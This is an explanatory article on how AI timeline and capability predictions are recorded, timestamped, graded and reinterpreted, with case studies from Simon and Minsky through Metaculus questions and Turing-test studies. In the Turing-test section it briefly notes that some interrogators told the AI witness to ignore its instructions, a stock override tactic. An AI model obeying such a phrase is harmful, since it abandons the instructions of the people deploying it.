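# How predictions about AI timelines and capabilities are recorded, scored, revised and reinterpreted

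## What an AI prediction is and what checking one requires

An AI prediction is a statement, made at a known time, about what artificial intelligence will be able to do and by when. People have published such statements since at least 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted what computers would be able to do in about fifty years. Enough of the dates have passed for anyone to compare the statements with what happened.

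Forecasters have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in a passage usually dated to 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Twenty years later, no machine came close. A 2022 forecasting tournament included superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and AI systems reached it in July 2025.

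Simon gave a deadline but no probability, so his prediction could be judged false once the twenty years had passed. A 2.3% forecast isn't proven wrong when the event happens, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gives that probability to many events will see about one in 43 of them occur. One surprise is therefore only weak evidence against the superforecasters, and checking them requires many more of their forecasts.

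### The early record, 1957 to 1970

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the printed text of a speech that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which are quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). He predicted that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as "possessing considerable aesthetic value". He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

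IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that Simon said in a 1994 interview that every prediction had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. Chess is the only one of the four predictions whose outcome is decided by the rules of a game. For the others, someone has to judge whether a theorem is important or whether critics have been persuaded, and Simon could make those judgments in his own favour.

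The mathematician Richard Bellman replied to the speech within the year. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* jokingly offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." The joke has a point, since events can at any time disprove a claim that something will never happen, but not a claim that it will happen some day.

Sources disagree about the date of Simon's sentence about "any work". *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in the online Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, dates it to 1965, with a deadline of 1985, and cites the book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline to 1980. The prediction failed by either deadline, but if it had come true in 1983, it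 would have met the 1985 deadline and missed the 1980 one.

The meaning of Simon's prediction is also disputed. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had general human-level machines in mind, because the same passage leaves people the jobs in which they keep a comparative advantage, such as work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. This is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage determines who does the work even where machines are better at everything. In the 1960 essay that Langlois examines, Simon imagined computers a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions and ten times faster at employee grievances, and concluded that the executives would handle the grievances. In the same essay, he expected the technical capability of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, though he put replacing eyes,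 hands and legs much further off. So the claim about capability should be read literally, and it failed. But Langlois thinks Simon's forecast that jobs would shift from assembly and routine maintenance to design, management and personal service held up remarkably well.

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, may never have made the prediction most often attached to his name. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, quotes Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Colleagues told Darrach that this was a little wishful and asked for fifteen years. The article is poor evidence of what Minsky told the reporter, and Muehlhauser gathers the reasons to doubt it. Histories of the field report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and he later called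 the quotation "made up". A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach complained that the article described things Darrach never saw. It also gives Turing's first name as "Ronald". However, Muehlhauser has not found a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved", which is a better prediction to hold him to because he wrote it himself.

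### The forms a prediction takes

Minsky's 1967 sentence also lacks a definite deadline, because he never said how long "a generation" was. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sets the deadline at 1997, which makes a generation 30 years. John Pierce of Bell Labs raised the same problem at a panel in 1961. When Minsky offered to bet on what an IBM 704 computer could eventually read, Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A dated prediction needs a start date, an end date, and an event defined clearly enough for strangers to recognise.

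Adding a probability to a dated prediction makes it more informative, because the checker can judge how surprising the outcome is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would, among other things, build a payment processing site from scratch on its own. Either outcome fits a 50% forecast, so a checker can test the researchers' judgement only across many such milestones.

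A percentage in a prediction may describe how well a machine will perform rather than how likely the prediction is to come true. Turing, in a sentence quoted by American Heritage, expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling computer from person after five minutes of questions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks renders this as a 70% chance that the computer fools the person, but Turing's wording implies a chance of at least 30%. In both versions the figure describes the machine's performance, and Turing did not say how confident he was in numerical terms.

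In a similar case from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario came closest to reality. The average answer was 23%, but the institute's report presented this as the probability of the rapid scenario. Readers objected, and according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the question's original wording in November. A month later, Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's results still gave 23% as the chance of that scenario.

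A full distribution spreads 100% over all possible dates, including never. The mathematician I. J. Good came close to giving one in 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided it came within a century, which he thought more likely than not. That gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989, with some probability left for never. Modern surveys ask each respondent for a few points, and analysts then fit curves to them and merge the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates merging by the median as having a high impact on the result, and reports very low confidence that it improves on earlier practice. A checker therefore needs the individual answers and the merging method as well as the headline date.

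A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which AI systems are scored, and forecasters can predict either the score on a given date or the date of a given score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* collected both kinds of forecast in spring 2026 from experts, superforecasters and the public. It used the time horizon measured by the organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April. The groups nearly agreed about the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. For the date of an eight-hour horizon, experts gave 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. The public's two answers are hard to reconcile, because they imply one doubling in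 eight months and then about ten years for less than one and a half more. METR also updated the benchmark with a newer model on 8 May, before the survey closed, so the record has to show the day each person answered.

The last form is the narrative scenario, a story with dated events. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems speeding up AI research until they far surpass people. To check a scenario like this, a reader has to break it into separate dated claims and find out where it falls among the futures its writers think possible.

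### Median, modal year and distribution

Suppose a forecaster spreads the chances for some milestone like this:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The modal, or most likely, year is 2027. The median date is mid-2030, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The forecaster can honestly give a journalist either year, even though the forecast implies an 80% chance that 2027 will end without the milestone having arrived. The forecast has no average date because it includes the possibility of "never", which can't be averaged with dates.

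If 2027 passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining 80% must be rescaled to 100%, so every remaining probability grows by a quarter. The most likely year becomes 2028, at about 19%. If the 25% is spread evenly over the 2030s, the cumulative probability now reaches 50% at the end of 2032. The median has moved two and a half years later, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

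*AI 2027* ran into this problem. One of its co-authors explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author's median had moved to 2028 during the writing. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other members had later medians, and the co-author suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile. When the group later published new medians, several newspapers compared them with the old modal year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* rejects that comparison but grants that the group's old medians had been hard to find. In the example above, comparing the new median with the old modal year would show a slip of more than five years, about twice the real one.

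### Who makes the predictions

AI researchers mostly predict through surveys. In the earliest one that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Nobody seems to have asked how sure they were. Researchers know the technology, but few of them have practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have that practice but usually know less about the technology. Company leaders see systems before release but also have investors to persuade. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, which is earlier than the LEAP experts expect.

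Online forecasting communities are made up of whoever chooses to take part. The forecasting site Metaculus combines all answers to a question into a community prediction, and the website AI Digest ran a public survey on AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers that survey. Scenario writers such as the AI Futures Project build their own models and publish new predicted dates as evidence comes in.

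People move between these groups. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most tasks) by 2030, and joined the LEAP panel that August. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares the groups over eighteen months. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This period favours people inclined to predict early dates, because AI moved faster than most people expected, whereas the ten years after Simon's speech would have favoured the sceptics.

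### From record to reinterpretation

Checking a prediction means taking a record of it, turning that record into a question, judging the answer, and scoring the prediction. The prediction is often revised along the way and reinterpreted afterwards. The 1957 chess prediction shows how much can go wrong at each step.

The record of a prediction is its exact wording, speaker and date. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists Simon's chess prediction under 1958 with a deadline of 1968, but Simon spoke in November 1957, so the ten-year deadline was November 1967.

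The question restates the prediction in a form that can be answered, and it comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide which answer is right. "The world's chess champion" is hard to restate this way because Deep Blue won a six-game match that was not for the title, and only people can hold the title. On a strict reading, Simon's clause about the rules applies and the prediction never failed, while on the ordinary reading it came true thirty years late. The resolution is someone's decision about which reading to use.

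A score then measures the gap between forecast and outcome. Simon stated no probability, so only the lateness is there to measure.

Forecasters also revise their predictions before the date arrives. In 1962, Good predicted that the machine that sets off an explosion in science would be built in 1978. By 1970, he was predicting about 1994, give or take ten years, but for an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person intellectually. Because the milestone changed too, the sixteen-year difference doesn't reflect only a change of mind about timing.

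Reinterpretation begins when people reread a prediction knowing the outcome. Simon's phrase "factor of four" makes a missed deadline sound like a small error. Decades after the Life article, Minsky recalled having shared a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no sign that Minsky had endorsed that estimate before 1981.

### Why AI is hard to check

Weather forecasts go through most of these steps every day with little argument, but AI forecasts rarely do, partly because people don't agree on what the milestones are. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists; superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will get an answer, but participants had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) instead defines a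 milestone, the "Automated Coder", as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The wording is clear, but no company is likely to face that choice, so whoever judges the question will have to guess what the managers would do.

Checking predictions can also take years. The Forecasting Research Institute could report outcomes for only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the next batch closes in 2030. Accuracy on the short-run questions showed no correlation with what participants believed about long-run risks.

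Tests of AI also become less informative over time. The program that beat Kasparov at chess could do nothing else, although some early AI researchers had believed that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Newer tests become uninformative sooner. For LEAP, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 the score was 94%. Only six points remain, so the 2030 question can hardly distinguish a forecaster who expected rapid progress after 2026 from one who expected almost none.

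## Databases, ledgers and timestamps for recording predictions

To check a prediction later, people need a record of its wording, speaker, date and deadline, the speaker's stated confidence, and a lasting copy of the source. Even professional forecasters lose track of their own predictions. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed its members' past dates for AGI, it found no numerical prediction from before 2018 by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. For 2018, it found a Metaculus entry giving a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and used it to guess that his median was about 2070.

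When a record is incomplete, whoever checks it has to fill the gaps, and how they do so can decide the verdict. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Methodology & scope* requires an entry to name a specific year or short window, but the archive gives Ng's sentence a deadline of 2021 and lists it as falsified.

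### How timestamps work and what they prove

When someone posts on a forum or enters a forecast on Metaculus, the site's server records the time. That record is only as trustworthy as the site's operator, who can change the database, and it is of little use if users can edit a post without leaving the old version visible. Some operators promise not to alter old entries. Calibration Ledger's *Track record*, for example, describes an append-only log in which each probability locks at posting. Readers still have to trust the operator unless outsiders keep copies.

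A web archive provides such a copy. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores a page and writes the time of capture into the copy's address as fourteen digits. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public list of predictions with verdicts, links to a copy stamped 20260702101305, which means 2 July 2026 at 10:13:05. The capture proves what the page contained at that moment, but not when the words first appeared or whether they are accurate. The page in this case is a 2022 article quoting a remark that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2016. Another link in the same entry has a single "2" in place of the fourteen digits, so it doesn't identify a particular capture.

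Forecasters sometimes want to fix a prediction now and reveal it later, for instance because it rests on confidential information. They can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 64-character string, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the text from its hash or find another text with the same hash. The forecaster adds a long random string to the prediction and publishes only the hash of the combined text. Without the random string, a reader could hash likely predictions ("AGI by 2028", "AGI by 2029") until one matched. Later the forecaster publishes the prediction and the random string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the original.

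A hash contains no date, so the forecaster has to publish it somewhere that records one. A forum post works, but readers must again trust the operator. OpenTimestamps, a free service, avoids this by combining many people's hashes into one and writing it to the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy and no single operator can rewrite. The date is accurate to within a few hours. Forecast Registry, a proposed scheme for certifying forecasts, mainly for the insurance industry, would use this method.

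A forecaster can seal several conflicting predictions and later open only the one that turned out right. For example, someone could publish ten hashes, one for each year from 2027 to 2036. The timestamp on the opened prediction would be genuine, but readers would learn nothing about the forecaster's skill. The remedy is for forecasters to number their sealed predictions in one public place and commit to opening all of them.

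### The first systematic database

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began the first systematic collection of AI predictions by paying Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature. They found 257 statements made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used those 95 to examine whether experts predict AI better than other people.

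*AI timeline prediction data* gives Armstrong's rules for reducing each statement to one date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% likelihood, and the median expert's date for a collection of expert opinions. If a person had predicted only partial AI, or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. Phrases like "within thirty years" required a judgement call. In a statement from 2010, the phrase gives 2040 if read as an end date, but 2025 if read as a range, because 2025 is the midpoint. Armstrong published the data with and without his own estimates and asked others to redo them. He also included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

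The experts' predicted dates varied widely, and were often fifty years apart. But 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed ones. They also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

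The comparison with past failures is weaker than it looks. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed had failed, whatever method its author used. The median predicted date in the database was 2030, so about half of the predictions still haven't come due.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. The public spreadsheet had a column for how each person reached the prediction, but none for expertise. One possible entry was "expert authority", meaning roughly an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, and Sotala agreed that the label was probably the source of the error. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and two others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. The expert group included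 Brad Darrach, the Life reporter behind the disputed Minsky quotation, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

Armstrong then recounted by occupation, separating people who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers:

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
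| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". The preference is slight among ordinary AI researchers, since nearly as many of them put AI more than 75 years away.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data containing 65 predictions. The group removed duplicates, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and survey results entered as single predictions, and it added some missing predictions. It also replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the latest year by which a statement implied AI was unlikely to exist, and the earliest by which it implied AI was likely to exist. Under Armstrong's rules, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated fifty years apart, which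 probably isn't what the speakers meant.

In the cleaned data, the predicted distance to AI stayed nearly the same as the decades passed, as it would if AI were always twenty years away. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years left until AI was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, which is too short a span to test "always". The six from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that a larger early survey was less optimistic. The apparent optimism of the early field may therefore partly reflect who chose to speak in public.

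AI Impacts found signs of the same bias in later data. It compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly matched them. The overall difference was around a decade. People with surprising views have more reason to publish them than people who expect little to happen for fifty years.

### Ledgers that grade predictions

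Recent projects also record whether predictions came true. The longest-running is the State of AI Report, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual review of the field. Each edition since 2018 ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks them as hits, partials or misses, with a one-line reason. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion. By the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The choice mattered more for the latest batch, which had 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses and scores 20% by the first method and 45% by the second.

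State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) prints every forecast beside its verdict, so outsiders can check the marking, and some of it is generous. In 2021 the report predicted that small models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with ten times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It counted this as a hit for a model that reached 89.53%, against the record of 90.88%, with about five times fewer parameters. It also counted as a hit a forecast that a large AI company would acquire or build a specialised chip company. According to a note, the 2024 slides had broadened that wording, although the report's rules forbid editing a prediction after publication. Still, regrading both as partials would lower the totals only to 45% and 56%.

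The larger problem is that the forecasts have no probabilities attached. The authors argue that their 48% hit rate is better than it sounds because most of their predictions are for unlikely events, but some clearly weren't. The hits include predictions that challengers would fail to weaken Nvidia's market position, that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, and that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019 (Waymo drove 1.45 million). One of the nine forecasts open for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027.", so the authors will have to choose a definition of AGI when they grade it.

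Since June 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger has collected what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. On 4 September 2026 it listed eleven, of which one had been judged a hit and four had been judged misses. The hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. On 21 November the ledger's news log, *The Wire* (2026), listed a report that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI model Claude had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The log marked the report as relevant to two claims that had no verdict in September.

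Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the AI Forecast Ledger's verdicts blind, and each entry has a dated history of changes. These safeguards protect against careless marking but not against a poor choice of test, because both models apply the criteria they are given. The ledger credits the Olympiad prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky because he had taken that side of a bet, but a person can sensibly bet on an event he thinks unlikely if the odds are good enough. The ledger's 15 August issue had twelve claims, but one of them, about AI agents earning revenue, had been removed three weeks later.

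AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, and labels its verdicts "AI-assisted editorial assessment". Several of the verdicts are doubtful. It counts a forecast of $100 billion in annual AI revenue at the big technology companies as confirmed by adding up all their cloud revenue, most of which isn't identifiably from AI. It also gives credit for the statement that no major lab has committed a fixed share of its computing power to alignment work, which is an observation about the present. Its hit rate ignores stated confidence, so Cotra's 80% forecast that AI will play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old by the end of 2026 would count the same if she had given it 55%.

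*The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database in which AI has tracked and marked tens of thousands of predictions on all subjects. The database ranks people by the Wilson score, a statistical estimate that allows for small samples. In its usual form, the score is the lower end of the range of hit rates compatible with a person's record. Someone with 90 hits in 100 predictions therefore scores higher (83%) than someone with 10 in 10 (72%). The same formula applied to the AI Forecast Ledger's one hit in five gives a range from 4% to 62%. Tabarrok, an economist, was surprised to find himself ranked first among individuals, and warned that some of what the AI had marked as his predictions seemed to be remarks about current events.

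### How selection sets the verdict

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, an initiative of Patrick Grady according to The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, sorts its entries into "closed (falsified)" and "open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so it can't show how often forecasters were right. Grady's stated purpose is neither ridicule nor vindication, and the archive is useful for finding quotations. A similar archive of the State of AI Report's predictions would include its 23 misses but omit its 33 hits.

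The counting rule also affects the results. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes one claim per person, for a total of 29, of which 12 date from the last ten years. A second version includes every claim, for a total of 44 from 30 people, with 21 from the last ten years. Musk accounts for six of the 44 claims, or 14%, but at most one of the 29. The first rule is better for asking how many people have missed a deadline, and the second for asking how often. According to the shorter list's headline, 12 of 29 named forecasters had set deadlines in the last ten years that "passed unmet". This is easy to misread as a 41% failure rate, but the list includes only people who missed a deadline.

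Only two of the 44 claims erred by being too pessimistic. Most of this imbalance could come from the inclusion rule, which requires the deadline to have passed, so it isn't strong evidence that AI forecasters are nearly always too optimistic. Suppose a sceptic said in 2020 that no AI would win Olympiad gold before 2040. That prediction failed in 2025, but its deadline is still fourteen years away, so the list would leave it out while including an optimist's failed prediction of gold by 2022.

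Lists of famous claims are also biased toward bold ones, because boldness helps make a claim famous. If 90 of 100 forecasts are cautious and come true 80% of the time, and the other 10 are bold and come true 20% of the time, the overall hit rate is 74%. A ledger that included only the ten bold forecasts would show a hit rate of 20%, the same as the AI Forecast Ledger's. The Ledger's figure offers some guidance on how to treat bold claims from prominent people, though five cases are too few to say much even about those.

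A fair track record counts every forecast that meets a rule chosen before anyone knows the outcomes. One commenter on *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked for a database of exact wordings or "some large random sample", and either would be fair. The rule could also be to count every claim in a single document. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades the claims of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. Another option is to count all of a platform's questions on a topic. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* covers all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions about AI. Whatever the rule, the count has to include forecasts that something would not happen and forecasts that events overtook before their deadline, and it should show how many forecasts remain open or unanswerable.

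HN Predictions' *The Ledger* comes close to this for one community, the technology forum Hacker News. By 29 November 2026 it had collected 14,035 forecasts on all subjects from 670 prediction threads going back to 2008. It had graded the 5,807 that had come due, of which 41% came true cleanly. The count mixes forecasts of very different difficulty. For example, the site lists a comment of 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month under the heading "Predicted it". The company did so a week later, but a correct forecast made one week ahead is little evidence of anyone's ability to predict events years ahead.

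## How a milestone is turned into a question with an answer

Nobody can grade the State of AI Report's forecast "AGI 2027" until someone decides what counts as AGI. Forecasting sites try to settle this in advance by writing resolution criteria. The best-known example for AI is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a Metaculus question that opened on 18 January 2020 and can stay open until 2200. About 1,800 people have answered it.

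Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's original criteria. To count as "weakly general", an AI system must do four things, all of them supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person:

- "reliably" pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a medal in a former contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a Winograd-style test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
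- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", which excludes a bundle of four specialised programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game.

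The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the vote comes much later.

In October 2026 the question was still open, and the median date on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. AI had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the question can't have still been open because AI lacked mathematical ability.

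### The written tests

A standard Winograd problem is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A person knows that "it" means the trophy, but the grammar also allows the suitcase. The Metaculus question names WinoGrande, a large collection of such problems, as a suitable test. Google's ST-MoE model scored 96% on it in 2022 after training on the task. In March 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model, which was within three points of the threshold.

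GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile, though it received most of the questions as text rather than as images. Later models read images well and solve far harder problems, so it is safe to treat both written tests as met.

The original criteria allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Models trained on much of the internet have very probably seen more than that, and companies rarely publish their training data, so a strict judge might have disqualified every leading model, however good it was at mathematics. The 2026 wording no longer includes this limit.

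### Montezuma's Revenge

In this 1984 game, the player explores a pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms. The Metaculus criterion therefore requires much more than finishing the level.

Programs built specially for exploration can find every room, but they usually take too long, and they can't discuss an SAT problem. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two of them over 50 runs each. One reached the last room in 62% of runs and the other in 60%, and their successful runs took a median of 42 million and 43 million frames, respectively. At 60 frames per second, the 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames, so a typical successful run took about twice as long as allowed.

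General-purpose models could probably do better now, though the evidence comes from other games. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), agents could learn from repeated attempts at a small dungeon game with rooms, keys and hazards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's coding tool, matched the best human score in every trial, taking 2.3 attempts on average compared with the best human's five. In *Schema* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explored 113 rooms of a maze drawn in text characters. Neither game tests whether a model can time a jump over a rolling skull using only the pixels on the screen.

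In the GPT-4 era, Matuschak was confident that a specially trained GPT-4 could pass the other three tests, but thought it ran much too slowly to play the game in real time. The criterion may not require real-time play, because it specifies the "equivalent" of 100 hours. A natural reading of that wording would let the game pause while the model computes its next move.

Nobody seems to have published a run in which a general-purpose model explores all 24 rooms within the limit. Companies have little reason to pay for one, since the result would impress few customers. Such a run would also be hard to judge, because current models were trained on walkthroughs of the game, and it isn't obvious that a model following a memorized map has "learned" the game from visual input. The question's author may not have foreseen this problem in 2020.

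### The Turing test and the end of the Loebner Prize

The Loebner finals were much harder than a short chat. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, the 2018 contest had four judges, four bots and four humans. In each of four rounds, every judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post calls this the hardest of the four Metaculus tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it.

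The format also doesn't fit well with the word "reliably" in the Metaculus criterion. If a bot imitated a human perfectly, each judge could do no better than toss a coin. The bot would then have an 11 in 16 chance (69%) of fooling at least two of four judges, so it would miss the medal nearly a third of the time.

The Loebner Prize ended after its 2019 contest, which used a different format without judges. Two years later, a Metaculus user still asked when it would award a silver medal. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) drew only five forecasters, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as ambiguous, so no forecast was judged right or wrong.

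The weakly general AI question remained usable after the prize ended because it specifies a test "of the type" that would win the prize. A question writer can guard against an institution's disappearance by describing its test instead of relying on its verdict, but someone must then decide which other tests are similar enough.

The strongest candidate came in March 2025, when *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose between them. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added 15-minute games, in which interrogators picked GPT-5 59% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 17% of the time, so they weren't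 all guessing at random.

These results show that AI can pass a standard Turing test, but a Loebner final was longer and had expert judges. Jones and Bergen recruited students and online workers as interrogators. The few interrogators who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions were the most accurate, though it isn't clear whether these tactics helped or skilled interrogators were more likely to choose them. Expert judges would surely try them. GPT-4.5 also needed instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang. With only a basic instruction to appear human, its success rate was 36%.

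In a Finnish experiment with longer games, described in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 judges question ChatGPT 5.2 and a human participant for 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail.

Judges in the long games asked only about five questions each, and they spent part of the time answering someone else's questions. The study counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, which is easier to satisfy with a small sample. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval includes an accuracy of about two-thirds.

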